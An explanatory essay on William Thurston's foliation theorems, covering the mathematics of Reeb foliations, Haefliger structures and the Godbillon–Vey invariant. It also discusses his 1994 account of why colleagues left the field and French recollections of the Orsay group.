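# Thurston's foliation theorems and the cost of proofs that others could not absorb

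## What did Thurston say happened to foliation theory?

William Thurston (1946–2012) was an American mathematician who studied the shapes of spaces, above all those of two and three dimensions. He took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1972 under Morris Hirsch and won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1982 (AMS, 2012). His first subject was the theory of foliations, which Gabai and Kerckhoff, in *William P. Thurston, 1946–2012*, list first among the many fields his work revolutionised. MacTutor's *William Paul Thurston* notes that his work on foliations also brought him the Oswald Veblen Geometry Prize in 1976. Thurston came to believe that this work had driven other people out of the subject. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he looked back at his early career and tried to work out why his colleagues had left.

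### Leaves, stripes and fabric

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. Examples include the surface of a ball and the surface of a doughnut, which mathematicians call a torus. A small patch of either surface looks like a plane, with two independent directions to move in, so both have dimension two. The space inside a room is part of a three-dimensional manifold.

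A foliation can be made from a square sheet of stretchy cloth ruled with parallel lines. Joining the top edge to the bottom edge makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus. If the lines match up at the seams, every point of the torus lies on exactly one line. What the lines do over a long distance depends on their slope. If the slope is a fraction, such as 2/3, each line closes up into a loop after a few turns around the torus. If the slope is an irrational number, such as the square root of 2, the lines never close up, and each one winds around forever, passing as near as you like to every point of the surface. In both cases, a small patch of the surface looks like a neat stack of parallel lines. Much of the subject concerns the difference between that simple local picture and what the lines do over the whole space.

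A foliation divides a manifold into layers, called leaves, that stack locally like sheets of paper. Its codimension is the dimension of the manifold minus the dimension of the leaves. A foliation of a torus by curves has codimension one, as does a foliation of a three-dimensional manifold by surfaces. A foliation of a three-dimensional manifold by curves has codimension two.

Some manifolds have no foliation. If you cover the surface of a ball with circles of latitude, the circles shrink to a point at each pole, where there is no leaf of the right kind. No other arrangement of curves avoids the problem. In 1935 the German mathematician Heinz Hopf asked whether the three-dimensional sphere has a foliation. That space is one dimension up from the surface of a ball. You can picture it as ordinary space with a single extra point added "at infinity", so that every straight line closes up into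 a loop.

Georges Reeb, working in Strasbourg, found a foliation of the 3-sphere and described it in his 1948 thesis. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics*, treat that thesis as the founding document of foliation theory. Reeb's construction has three steps.

1. Split the three-dimensional sphere into two solid doughnuts. Place one in ordinary space. Everything outside it, together with the point at infinity, forms a second solid doughnut, whose core is the vertical line through the hole of the first. The two share a boundary, which is a torus. That torus is the first leaf.
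2. Fill the inside of each doughnut. Start with a solid cylinder, infinitely long, and stack deep cups inside it, one within the next. The wall of each cup runs on for ever, getting closer to the wall of the cylinder without touching it.
3. Roll the cylinder up into a ring, so that its length wraps round and round the doughnut and the cups land on one another. Each cup becomes a leaf that starts with a rounded bottom and then winds endlessly around the inside, creeping up on the boundary torus.

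The result has a single closed leaf, the torus, and two families of infinite leaves, one approaching the torus from each side. Every leaf is a surface, so the codimension is one.

In a short text for the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians, Thurston called a foliation "a manifold made out of a striped fabric", with infinitely thin stripes and no space between them. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos think this conveys the idea better than any formal definition would. Thurston also used the image to state the main problem of the field. Nariman quotes him in *Foliations and Diffeomorphism Groups* as asking which manifolds one could make from a large supply of some fabric if the patterns had to match along the seams.

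### A reply that began somewhere else

Thurston's 1994 essay began as a reply to Jaffe and Quinn rather than as a memoir of foliations. In *Theoretical Mathematics*, published the year before, they had argued that mathematicians should separate speculation from rigorous proof and label each honestly. Their cautionary examples included a few lines on Thurston's later work on three-dimensional manifolds, and he did not recognise himself in the description. He thought they had reduced the social life of mathematics to a single scale from speculation to rigour and left out most of what matters. Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, point out that people who quote the essay often forget it was a defence of his own mathematics.

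The lines Thurston objected to do not mention foliations. He raised the subject himself, as the experience that had made him work differently afterwards. This matters because the story supports his argument. If fast and complete publication had emptied one field, he had a reason to go slowly in the next. He also wrote it some twenty years after the events, and admitted that he felt awkward about it and had regrets about parts of his career.

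### What he remembered

Thurston recalled that when he came to the subject as a graduate student, it was a centre of attention for topologists (who study shapes up to stretching), people who worked on dynamical systems, and differential geometers. He fairly quickly proved what he called "some dramatic theorems". One gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a manifold to have a foliation, which settled the question of existence for a large class of manifolds. He wrote respectable papers and published at least the most important results.

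But he could prove things faster than he could write them down, and a backlog built up.

Within a couple of years, Thurston said, a "dramatic evacuation" of the field began. Mathematicians told him they were giving or receiving advice to keep out of foliations because, they said, he was cleaning the subject out. Some told him he was "killing the field", which he said they meant as a compliment. Graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and fairly soon he too moved on to other interests.

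The odd compliment makes sense only if one sees a field as a list of open questions. On that view, answering all of them is the best thing anyone can do for the field, and nobody has a reason to stay once that is done. By the same reasoning, the advisers who sent their students elsewhere were acting sensibly, because a doctoral student needs a problem that is likely to stay open for three or four years.

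Thurston thought that foliation theory had still had many interesting questions, probably within reach, when most people left it, and that it still had them in 1994. The few people who stayed or came in later had found new things. He believed that important work in neighbouring areas would have gone much faster if mathematicians had kept pursuing foliation theory vigorously. By then, few people understood anything close to what the experts had known in the 1970s. These are his judgements, and he did not list the questions he had in mind. If he was right, the usual explanation for why a subject dies, that it is finished, does not apply here. He offered two other explanations.

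### Hard to enter, little to win

Thurston's first explanation was the entry barrier, the effort a newcomer needs to follow and use the main proofs. He blamed his own papers for much of it. He had written them in what he called "a conventional, formidable mathematician's style", and they relied on readers who shared a certain background and certain insights. Foliation theory was young and opportunistic, and it had no standard background of the kind that readers in an older field might have learned from the same textbooks. He used whatever mathematics he had picked up from other people, and his papers had no room to explain it. They recorded his conclusions and the top layer of his reasoning, but not the long reflection that had often led to them.

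Thurston also included remarks that meant a great deal to him and almost nothing to most readers. His example is the sentence that the Godbillon–Vey invariant, a quantity calculated from a foliation, measures the foliation's "helical wobble". This is very useful to someone who has the right picture in mind, but he admitted that it remained a mystery to most mathematicians. He thought many students and colleagues found the proofs of the key theorems too hard to learn and gave up.

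The second explanation is about what others in the field stood to gain. As a young man, Thurston had assumed that mathematicians wanted answers, a stock of powerful theorems to apply to further questions. He came to think that they wanted to understand things for themselves even more than they wanted answers. He also thought they wanted theorem credit, the recognition for proving a result first. Grades, letters of recommendation, hiring, promotion and prizes all depend on people judging one another, and in his view mathematicians rely heavily on theorems when they do this.

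Thurston never spells out the last step. He writes that people want and need credit, then skips ahead a few years to his next subject. But he implies fairly clearly that whoever proves a field's main theorems in a rush takes the credit others would have earned, leaving them to seek it in another field. This reading fits his later account of how being slow to publish proofs about three-dimensional manifolds left room for others to earn credit.

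These two complaints would have reinforced each other. A student in 1975 who considered spending two years learning to read Thurston's papers would also have worried that he would prove any new result before she did, or that it was already in his backlog. Clearer papers would have shortened the two years but not eased that second worry. Thurston does not separate the two effects or say which he thinks was larger, and his testimony alone is not enough to tell.

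Jaffe and Quinn also used credit to explain how fields die. They argued that mathematicians do not give credit twice for the same result, so when somebody claims a theorem without a full proof, others have little reason to do the hard work of supplying one. People leave, and a "dead area" forms. Their remedy was for mathematicians either to give complete proofs or to label the work as conjecture. Foliation theory is a difficult case for that remedy, because Thurston had published proofs of his most important theorems and, by his account, people left anyway. The backlog of unwritten results may have contributed to the decline in the way Jaffe and Quinn describe, but it cannot explain why students found the published proofs so forbidding.

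### What a theorem is for

Both explanations rest on a claim about what mathematicians produce. Thurston said that asking how mathematicians prove theorems assumes that progress consists of proving them, so he preferred to ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics. Part of his evidence was the reaction to the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof relied on a massive computer calculation and caused a long controversy. Thurston thought that people accepted the result but still wanted to understand why it was true. He compared them to a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the printout was not what he wanted.

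Understanding, in this sense, is more than being able to repeat a definition. Thurston's illustration is the derivative, which students meet in their first weeks of calculus. One can think of it as:

- the ratio of an infinitely small change in a function's value to the infinitely small change that caused it;
- a set of rules for manipulating symbols, by which xⁿ becomes nxⁿ⁻¹ and sin x becomes cos x;
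- a logical condition: f′(x) = d if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that (f(x + Δx) − f(x))/Δx lies within ε of d whenever 0 < |Δx| < δ;
- the slope of the line that just touches the graph;
- a speed at an instant, if the function gives position over time;
- the best straight-line approximation to the function near a point;
- what appears when one looks at the graph under stronger and stronger microscopes.

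Thurston insisted that these are ways of thinking about one thing, not rival definitions. He remembered working hard to absorb each one separately and then having to reconcile it with the others. Someone who has only the third can check a proof, but someone who has all seven can also guess what will be true, because a question that looks hopeless in symbols may be obvious when pictured as a moving car. The list has no natural end. Thurston jumped to entry 37, a sentence about Lagrangian sections and flat connections that would baffle most mathematics graduates, and remarked that "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation".

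When an author translates ideas into precise formal language, the differences between the seven ways of thinking tend to disappear. The reader has to guess which one the author had in mind, which specialists do well. Thurston estimated that within a subfield, one person can often explain the solution of a major problem to another in a few minutes of talk, with gestures and sketches. The same proof would take an hour as a lecture, or fifteen to twenty pages as a paper, which a member of the subfield could read in a few hours or perhaps days. He compared reading such a paper to buying a toaster with a 16-page manual, which anyone who already knows toasters can ignore. He used the word "infrastructure" for the concepts, examples and mental pictures that make this possible, and he wanted mathematicians to put far more of their energy into it and less into the latest results. Outsiders to a subfield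 lack this background and have only the written paper. This helps explain the trouble with the foliation papers, because in the early 1970s nearly everyone in the field was, to some degree, an outsider to what Thurston was doing.

Thurston explained the social side of his argument by comparing mathematics to soccer. A match may have only one or two goals, scored by one or two players, but nobody concludes that the other players wasted their time. He thought mathematicians likewise advance as a group with shared ideas, and that somebody will almost inevitably prove certain theorems along the way. Who proves them first is partly luck, though a few people are better placed than others. The group then has to learn each new theorem and use it. Even if one person could prove all these theorems alone, Thurston wrote, "they are wasted if nobody else learns them".

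This claim may be too strong. People can use a theorem without knowing its proof, much as engineers use tables they could not have computed, and Thurston says later in the essay that mathematicians sometimes want a result only to quote and rely on. A theorem that nobody has absorbed well enough to explain it, adapt it and use its ideas elsewhere can still save someone from hunting for a counterexample that does not exist. But it cannot supply the ideas for the next theorem, and if everyone in a field only quotes results, nobody can continue the work when the prover leaves.

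The essay also discusses machine-checked proofs, which no person needs to read. Unlike an ordinary proof, which uses words, symbols and pictures that people who know the subject can follow and find convincing, a machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, such as Lean, and a computer verifies every step. Thurston expected to learn a lot from machine-checked proofs and predicted that programs for writing them would become standard tools for mathematicians before too many years. In 1994, however, he judged formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being.

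## What had he proved, and why was it hard to learn?

When Thurston began, topologists had constructed foliations on some manifolds and ruled them out on others, but for most manifolds they didn't know whether one existed in almost any codimension. By 1976 he had reduced the question in codimension one to a short calculation, and in higher codimensions to a problem that topologists already had tools for. His theorems are short, but the proofs draw on half a dozen subjects, and even one of his passing remarks can take pages to explain.

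### Tiles that have to fit together

Each point of a foliated manifold has a plane tangent to the leaf through it. Together these planes form a plane field, which is a smooth choice of one plane at every point. A manifold with no plane field of a given dimension therefore cannot have a foliation of that dimension.

A plane field does not always give a foliation. The field is like a room full of tiny tiles hanging in the air, with a tilt that varies smoothly from place to place, and it gives a foliation only if the tiles join up into surfaces. You can test this by walking in a small square, forward, left, back and right, always moving along the tiles. You finish at the height where you started if the tiles lie on a stack of surfaces. If they twist like the blades of a propeller, you finish slightly above or below, and no stack of surfaces fits them.

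Short line segments in a smooth field always join up into curves, but for leaves of dimension two or more, most plane fields do not fit together into leaves. Lawson (1974), in *Foliations*, compares this to the gap between ordinary and partial differential equations. Topologists therefore asked whether one can turn the planes gradually, keeping the field smooth throughout, until they fit. If so, they call the plane field homotopic to a foliation.

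The tiles may have to turn a long way. Each point of the 3-sphere can be written as a pair of complex numbers Z, of total length one. The arrow iZ then points along the sphere and is never zero, so the tiles perpendicular to these arrows form a plane field. Lawson shows that no codimension-one foliation has leaves that all these arrows cross. His proof uses Sergei Novikov's theorem that every smooth codimension-one foliation of the 3-sphere contains a copy of Reeb's foliated doughnut, and so has a closed leaf. That leaf would cut the sphere in two. If the arrows all crossed it in the same direction, moving every point along its arrow would push one half into its own interior. This is impossible because the motion is a rigid rotation, which preserves volume.

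Before Thurston, people proved existence one family of manifolds at a time. In dimension three, combining Reeb's doughnut with James Alexander's 1923 method of cutting up manifolds gives a codimension-one foliation of every closed orientable manifold (one that is finite in extent and has no edge). John Wood proved the non-orientable case. The next sphere to be foliated was the 5-sphere, which Lawson did in 1971.

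Lawson's construction begins with a cubic polynomial in three complex variables. The 5-sphere consists of the points at distance one from the origin, and the points where the polynomial vanishes form a three-dimensional axis inside it. Away from the axis, the polynomial's value is a non-zero complex number, so it has an angle. The points that share an angle form a four-dimensional sheet, and the sheets meet along the axis like the pages of a book at its spine. Lawson put a tube around the axis and bent the sheets so that they spiral towards its wall without reaching it. A cubic curve is a torus, which projects onto a circle, and the tube therefore projects onto a solid doughnut. Lawson filled the tube by lifting Reeb's foliation of the doughnut back to it.

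A similar argument uses a foliation of the m-sphere to construct one of the (2m − 3)-sphere, which gives foliations in dimensions 7, 11, 19 and so on. Alan Durfee and Itiro Tamura then independently found foliations of all the odd-dimensional spheres. Tamura later foliated a wider class of manifolds, but each advance relied on special knowledge of the manifolds involved. Lawson wrote that an earlier group of these results had "fairly well exhausted the theorems possible from known classification results".

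In higher codimension there was also a negative result, Raoul Bott's 1970 proof that some plane fields cannot be turned into a foliation at all. His test uses Pontryagin classes, which record how a family of planes twists as one moves around a manifold. For a foliation of codimension q, every product of degree above 2q in the Pontryagin classes of the directions perpendicular to the leaves must vanish. This test excludes no plane fields of codimension one. Bott's examples were complex projective spaces. The one with five complex dimensions has plane fields of codimension two, and all of them fail the test.

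### The Euler characteristic decides

In *Existence of codimension-one foliations (1976)*, Thurston proved that a closed manifold has a smooth codimension-one foliation exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. The Euler characteristic is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional ones when the manifold is divided into cells (points, edges, faces, solid pieces and so on). This number is the same however the manifold is divided.

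Mathematicians already knew half of the theorem, that a closed manifold with a codimension-one foliation has Euler characteristic zero. At each point, a single line is perpendicular to the leaf. If you can choose a direction along these lines consistently, you get a smoothly varying field of nonzero arrows. By a theorem of Henri Poincaré and Heinz Hopf, the zeros of any field of arrows on a closed manifold, counted with suitable signs, add up to the Euler characteristic. This field has no zeros, so the Euler characteristic is zero. If you can't choose the directions consistently, you can do so on a manifold that covers the original twice. Its Euler characteristic is zero by the same argument and is double that of the original, so the original's is zero too.

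The calculation is quick for spheres. The 2-sphere is the surface of a tetrahedron with the corners rounded off, and the higher spheres come from higher-dimensional versions of a tetrahedron. One can cut a torus into one point, two edges and a square.

| Manifold | Count of cells | Euler characteristic | Codimension-one foliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-sphere | 4 − 6 + 4 | 2 | no |
| 3-sphere | 5 − 10 + 10 − 5 | 0 | yes |
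| 4-sphere | 6 − 15 + 20 − 15 + 6 | 2 | no |
| 5-sphere | 7 − 21 + 35 − 35 + 21 − 7 | 0 | yes |
| Torus | 1 − 2 + 1 | 0 | yes |

Every closed manifold of odd dimension has Euler characteristic zero, so by Thurston's theorem each has a codimension-one foliation. It covers the odd spheres and all the other cases that Lawson, Durfee and Tamura had worked through, without requiring any knowledge of the particular manifold.

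Thurston's theorem also answers a question that Lawson had listed as open, whether a manifold with non-zero signature could have a codimension-one foliation. The signature is a whole number, calculated in dimension four from how surfaces inside the manifold cross each other. Existing methods could not handle manifolds with non-zero signature. Lawson gave a four-dimensional example with signature 2 and Euler characteristic 0, built by joining two complex projective planes to two copies of a circle times a 3-sphere. By Thurston's theorem, this manifold has a codimension-one foliation.

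Thurston proved that every codimension-one plane field on a closed manifold is homotopic to a foliation, which is a stronger result than the existence of a foliation. This includes plane fields on the 3-sphere, which Wood's earlier theorem for three-dimensional manifolds had already covered.

"Smooth" in these theorems means that one can differentiate as often as one likes. One cannot strengthen it to "real-analytic", meaning that power series describe the foliation near each point, because André Haefliger had proved that no sphere has a real-analytic foliation of codimension one. Reeb's foliation is smooth but not real-analytic, because its cups flatten against the wall of the doughnut faster than any power series allows.

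### Haefliger structures

Thurston's proofs start from a looser kind of foliation that Haefliger had introduced in his thesis, published in 1958. Near any point, a map into q-dimensional space that is constant along the leaves describes a foliation of codimension q. For a stack of surfaces, the map is the height. Where two of these maps overlap, a smooth, reversible change of coordinates turns one into the other. In a true foliation, the maps must also vary in all q directions at every point, so that the leaves never pinch or merge. Haefliger kept the rule about overlaps but dropped this last requirement, and the result is now called a Haefliger structure.

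For example, height above the ground is a Haefliger structure of codimension one on the 2-sphere. Its layers are the circles of latitude, and the two poles are singularities, which a foliation cannot have. Even a constant function counts as a Haefliger structure, with a single layer that fills the whole manifold.

This looseness lets a Haefliger structure on one manifold pull back along any map from another. A foliation might not pull back to a foliation, because the map may run along the leaves instead of across them. Haefliger used this property of his structures to build a single space, BΓ_q, that carries a universal structure of codimension q. Every Haefliger structure of codimension q on a manifold M comes from a map of M into BΓ_q. If two maps can be deformed into each other, their structures are concordant, meaning that they sit at the two ends of one structure on M × [0, 1]. A question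 about layers thus becomes a question about maps up to deformation, which is the subject of homotopy theory.

To turn a Haefliger structure into a foliation, one has to remove its singularities. Haefliger could do this on an open manifold, one with no closed piece, using methods that Anthony Phillips and Mikhail Gromov had developed. Lawson describes this as "pushing the difficulties out to infinity", which doesn't work on a closed manifold because it has no infinity to push them to. Thurston solved the problem for closed manifolds, first in codimension two and above and then in codimension one.

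### Removing singularities and filling holes

The codimension-one proof is easiest to picture on a three-dimensional manifold. Any function gives a Haefliger structure to start from. The manifold's Euler characteristic is zero, so it also has a plane field to indicate which way the leaves should run.

The next step is to cut the manifold into tetrahedra so small that the planes in each one are nearly parallel. After a slight adjustment makes the faces cut cleanly across the planes, one can build a true foliation in a thin layer around all the faces. The singularities are now confined to the insides of the tetrahedra, which become holes to fill.

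Each hole is a ball, and the leaves around it meet its surface in a pattern of curves. The mathematics blog *And Other Withered Stumps Of Time* describes the pattern as one highest point, one lowest point and curves that spiral between them. If the curves were closed rings, like circles of latitude, you could fill the ball with a stack of discs, one for each ring. But a spiral is at a different height after each trip around the ball, so the edges of the discs do not match the curves.

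One solution is to drill a tunnel through the part that already has leaves, from the top of the hole round to its bottom. The tunnel and the hole together form a solid doughnut, and the mismatch in the spirals becomes a smooth, reversible map from a circle to itself. Results about such maps, including a theorem of Michel Herman, make it possible to split the mismatch into simple rotations, and a copy of Reeb's foliated doughnut can take up each one. In higher dimensions the holes are harder to fill, but the approach is similar. Gaël Meigniez later gave a more elementary proof of the theorem in *Regularization and minimization of Gamma1-structures* (2009).

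You can draw Reeb's foliation, but nobody would try to draw the one this construction produces on the 5-sphere, with its thousands of tiny holes and plugs. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, Thurston wrote in the introduction to his 1976 paper that his method was local, which made the foliations hard to picture, and he called for further work with the more geometrical methods of his predecessors. A reader could therefore follow every step and still have little idea what a typical foliation looks like.

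### Higher codimension, and a theorem about shuffling

Thurston had already dealt with the higher codimensions in *The theory of foliations of codimension greater than one* (1974). The directions perpendicular to a plane field at each point form its normal bundle. Thurston proved that a plane field of codimension two or more on a closed manifold is homotopic to a foliation exactly when its normal bundle is also the normal bundle of some Haefliger structure.

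A map from M into a standard space called BGL_q describes the normal bundle, and there is a natural map from BΓ_q to BGL_q. The plane field is homotopic to a foliation if and only if the map M → BGL_q lifts to a map M → BΓ_q. This condition involves no geometry. One builds the lift over the points, edges, faces and higher cells of M in turn, using homotopy theory to identify possible obstructions at each stage.

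When Lawson wrote his survey, four separate constructions had produced foliations of the 7-sphere in codimensions 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, but none in codimension 2. Thurston's theorem supplied one at once, because the 7-sphere has a plane field of codimension 2 whose normal bundle is trivial, and a trivial bundle always comes from a Haefliger structure. Lawson had just written that very little was known about higher codimension on closed manifolds, and he had to add a note in proof to report Thurston's "startling and beautiful" theory.

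Using the theorem requires knowledge of BΓ_q, which Thurston connected to an apparently unrelated subject: the smooth, reversible rearrangements of q-dimensional space that leave every point outside some bounded region fixed. These rearrangements form a group, because one can carry out two in a row and undo any of them. John Mather had found a link between them and Haefliger structures when q is 1. Thurston announced the general version, now called the Mather–Thurston theorem, in *Foliations and Groups of Diffeomorphisms* (1974).

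The theorem compares two spaces. One, written B\overline{Diff}_c(R^q), classifies families of q-dimensional spaces whose points a foliation matches up from one member of the family to the next, with nothing moving far out. The other is Ω^q B\overline{Γ}_q. Here B\overline{Γ}_q is the version of BΓ_q for structures whose normal bundle has no twist, and Ω^q stands for the ways to map a q-dimensional cube into it with the whole boundary going to a single point. Each foliated family is also a Haefliger structure, which gives a map

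B\overline{Diff}_c(R^q) → Ω^q B\overline{Γ}_q.

Thurston proved that this map is an isomorphism on homology. Homology is a way of counting holes of each dimension, so the two spaces have the same holes, but they do not have the same shape. Thurston points out that the order in which one travels around loops matters a great deal in the space on the left and not at all in the space on the right.

Thurston used a fact about shuffles to produce foliations. Haefliger had shown that every sphere of dimension q or less inside B\overline{Γ}_q can shrink to a point. By the Mather–Thurston theorem, the spheres of dimension q + 1 correspond to what remains of the group of shuffles when one ignores the order of operations. Herman had proved that nothing remains of the corresponding group on a torus. Thurston used this to show that nothing remains for shuffles of q-dimensional space either, so the spheres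 of dimension q + 1 also shrink to a point.

For a field of two-dimensional planes on a manifold of dimension q + 2, where q is at least 2, an obstruction to the lift into BΓ_q can come only from a sphere of dimension q + 1 or less that cannot be shrunk to a point, and there are no such spheres. The lift therefore exists, and by Thurston's theorem for higher codimension the field is homotopic to a foliation. So on any closed manifold of dimension four or more, you can deform every field of two-dimensional planes into a foliation by surfaces. The proof relies on a theorem about rearranging the points of a torus.

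### "The helical wobble of a foliation"

Thurston's remark about the Godbillon–Vey invariant, which Claude Godbillon and Jacques Vey discovered in Strasbourg in 1971, is a good test of how hard the field was to enter. The remark is only one sentence long, but understanding it takes a definition, a calculation and a picture.

Suppose a three-dimensional manifold is foliated by surfaces, called leaves, with a consistent choice of "up" across them. A 1-form is a rule that assigns a number to each small step. Let w be a 1-form that gives zero for a step along a leaf and a positive number for a step up. The product ∧ changes sign when you swap two 1-forms, so w∧w = 0. The derivative d measures how much a form's total differs between two nearby routes with the same endpoints, and applying d twice always gives zero.

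The tiles fit together exactly when w∧dw = 0. In that case there is another 1-form h such that

dw = h∧w.

If w measures the distance to the next leaf, h measures the proportional rate at which that distance grows as you walk along the leaf. The Godbillon–Vey invariant is the class of h∧dh. On a closed three-dimensional manifold, you can integrate it to get a single number.

This number depends only on the foliation, not on the choices of w and h. If you replace h by h + fw for any function f, h∧dh changes by −d(f dw). If you replace w by gw for a positive function g, h becomes h + d(log g), and h∧dh changes by d(log g · dh). Both changes are d of something, so both integrate to zero over a closed manifold.

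For a while nobody knew whether the number could be anything other than zero. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos report that Robert Roussarie heard the question at a meeting in Oberwolfach in May 1971 and immediately found an example, on a compact quotient of a group of matrices. In modern notation the group is PSL(2,R), the 2 × 2 real matrices with determinant one, where a matrix and its negative count as the same. It has three 1-forms a, b and c that look the same at every point and satisfy

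- da = a∧b
- db = a∧c
- dc = b∧c

Take w = a. Since a∧da = a∧a∧b = 0, this defines a foliation. Then:

1. dw = a∧b = −b∧a, so h = −b.
2. dh = −db = −a∧c.
3. h∧dh = (−b)∧(−a∧c) = b∧a∧c = −a∧b∧c.

The form a∧b∧c measures volume, so it is nowhere zero and its integral over the whole space cannot be zero. The calculation takes three lines, but it does not yet describe a wobble.

The group PSL(2,R) can be viewed as the space of arrows of length one in the hyperbolic plane, a surface of constant negative curvature where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. PSL(2,R) consists of the plane's orientation-preserving rigid motions, and exactly one of these carries a given arrow to any other. Each element of the group therefore corresponds to a position and a direction in the plane. The foliation puts two arrows on the same leaf if the straight lines they point along lead to the same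 point at infinity.

In 1973, Bruce Reinhart and John Wood found a formula that explains the wobble in terms of lengths and angles. Draw the curves that cross the leaves at right angles. Let κ be how sharply such a curve bends at a point, and let τ be its torsion, the rate at which it twists out of the plane in which it is bending. A circle has bend but no torsion, and a helix, like the rail of a spiral staircase, has both. Let ℓ measure how much the leaf itself twists at that point. With suitable signs, the invariant is the integral over the whole manifold of

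κ²(τ − ℓ).

Where neighbouring leaves stay the same distance apart, the perpendicular curves are straight, κ is zero, and that part of the manifold contributes nothing to the invariant. Where the curves bend, the leaves are closer together on the inside of the bend. At every point, you can draw an arrow on the leaf in the direction in which the gap to the next leaf closes fastest. If the arrow keeps turning as you move from leaf to leaf, like the steps of a spiral staircase, the foliation has a helical wobble. The invariant adds up this turning, with more weight where the gap closes faster.

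In the hyperbolic example, if you turn slowly on the spot at one point in the plane, you cross leaf after leaf, because you keep facing a different point on the horizon. On each leaf, the gap closes fastest in the direction directly away from the point you are facing, so that direction also goes round once in a full turn. The lecture slides *Foliations* illustrate the helical wobble in the same space of arrows. A 2020 paper on fluids, *The Godbillon-Vey Invariant as Topological Vorticity Compression and Obstruction to Steady Flow*, similarly interprets the invariant as the helical compression and stretching of the lines around which a fluid spins.

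In *Noncobordant foliations of S³* (1972), Thurston showed that the invariant takes every real value on the 3-sphere. For the arrows on a closed hyperbolic surface, the calculation above gives 2π times the area of the surface, apart from the sign, but those areas come only in multiples of 4π. As Ohshika and Papadopoulos explain in *A Glimpse into Thurston's Work* (2020), Thurston instead used polygons in the hyperbolic plane, whose area can be any positive number. Gluing two copies of a polygon together along their edges gives a sphere with a few corners. Away from the corners, the arrows on this sphere have the same kind of foliation as before. You can then bend the leaves into spirals near each corner and fill the holes with Reeb's doughnuts, which add nothing to the invariant. With the right gluing, the result is the 3-sphere, and the invariant is a fixed multiple of the polygon's area.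 A mirror image reverses the sign, which gives the negative values, and Reeb's own foliation gives zero.

It follows that the 3-sphere has uncountably many foliations, no two of which are cobordant. Two foliated manifolds are cobordant if together they form the boundary of a foliated manifold one dimension higher, and cobordant foliations have the same Godbillon–Vey number. Lawson asked whether every foliation with number zero is the boundary of a foliated manifold. *Foliations*, a set of slides on what was left to do after Thurston, still lists this as the main open problem.

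Other mathematicians are still working with the construction. *Foliation surgeries and the concordance groups of foliated spheres* (2025) adapts it to give explicit Haefliger structures on odd-dimensional spheres. *Real analytic lift of foliations of Thurston and Tsuboi* (Kitano, Mitsumatsu and Morita, 2026) also starts from Thurston's foliations of the 3-sphere.

### What the papers took for granted

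The 1972 paper is four pages long. When Thurston sent the preprint to John Milnor, a leading topologist, Milnor replied with a five-page letter about it. The 1974 announcement of the Mather–Thurston theorem is also four pages long. It lists sixteen references, four of which were not yet published, and only sketches where the proofs come from.

Thurston sometimes passed up chances to explain more. Ohshika and Papadopoulos recount that he submitted his doctoral thesis to a journal and withdrew it when the referee asked for more explanation. Haefliger later said that Thurston was busy proving more theorems.

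Lawson's survey would have helped a newcomer with much of the background, but it appeared only in 1974 and was already out of date in places. A graduate student who opened the original papers needed to know:

- **Differential forms and cohomology**, well enough to read the definition of the Godbillon–Vey invariant and see why the choices do not matter. Godbillon and Vey's own paper was a short note in French. The 1972 paper also cites work by Israel Gelfand and Dmitry Fuks that had appeared in Russian.
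- **Haefliger structures and their classifying spaces**, mostly from Haefliger's own papers. Richard Palais, reviewing the one that introduced the idea, counted "several hundred preliminary definitions" and predicted that the formalism would put off many interested readers.
- **Homotopy theory**, including loop spaces and the method of building a map one cell at a time. Without it, a student could not even tell what the 1974 theorem on higher codimension was good for.
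- **Bott's work on Pontryagin classes**, to understand which plane fields cannot become foliations.
- **Groups of shuffles**, through recent results by Mather, Herman and David Epstein. Mather's *Integrability in Codimension 1* (1973) alone runs to 39 pages, and both of Thurston's 1974 papers cite it as still to appear.
- **Fine triangulations**, the cutting of a manifold into tiny cells that lie at good angles to a plane field. For background, the paper on higher codimension cites Hassler Whitney's 1957 book *Geometric Integration Theory*.
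- **Hyperbolic geometry**, which few topologists knew at the time. Norbert A'Campo once asked Thurston where he had learned about it, and Thurston said that his father had first told him.

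## Did the field really empty, and was Thurston the cause?

France is a good place to check Thurston's story because it was the world centre of foliation theory when he started, and several people who worked there have since written down their memories. They confirm that one strong group broke up. But other groups carried on, and many of the people who left moved to a new subject that Thurston had started.

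### The end of the Orsay group

In the early 1970s, foliations were a busy research topic at Orsay, a new mathematics department south of Paris. Thurston first went there in 1972. Norbert A'Campo, in a recollection collected by Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, recalls that Orsay had offered a position to Morris Hirsch, who accepted but then changed his mind because he did not want to leave a very good student. That student was Thurston, and Harold Rosenberg and Larry Siebenmann invited him instead. On the same trip, Thurston went to a meeting on foliations at Plans-sur-Bex, a village in the Swiss Alps. So many people wanted to come that the organisers almost had to refuse some, and the classroom in the village school did not have enough chairs.

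Thurston then solved all the major open problems in four or five years, and Laudenbach and Papadopoulos write that this "eventually led to the disappearance of the Orsay foliation group". Laudenbach helped run a seminar at Orsay in those years, so he was in a position to know. They also write that the field as a whole stagnated, but they support this by quoting Thurston's essay, so it is not independent evidence. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Legacy of William Thurston* includes the story that mathematicians advised their students to stay away, which probably comes from the essay too. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos were also writing a tribute to record Thurston's influence on French mathematics, which gave them some reason to make his effects look large.

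Valentin Poénaru, Rosenberg, Francis Sergeraert, A'Campo, Gilbert Levitt and Albert Fathi all contributed memories of Orsay, and none of them mentions a warning to avoid foliations. Levitt's account comes closest to describing one. In about 1976 he took a graduate course on foliations there, taught by the British topologist David Epstein. The next year he began a doctorate with Rosenberg, who had him study Thurston's unpublished thesis, and Levitt's first paper was more or less a write-up of it. Rosenberg then advised him to move to the neighboring subject of foliations of surfaces, which Thurston had just transformed. So Orsay was still training students in foliations two years after Thurston published his theorem on higher codimension.

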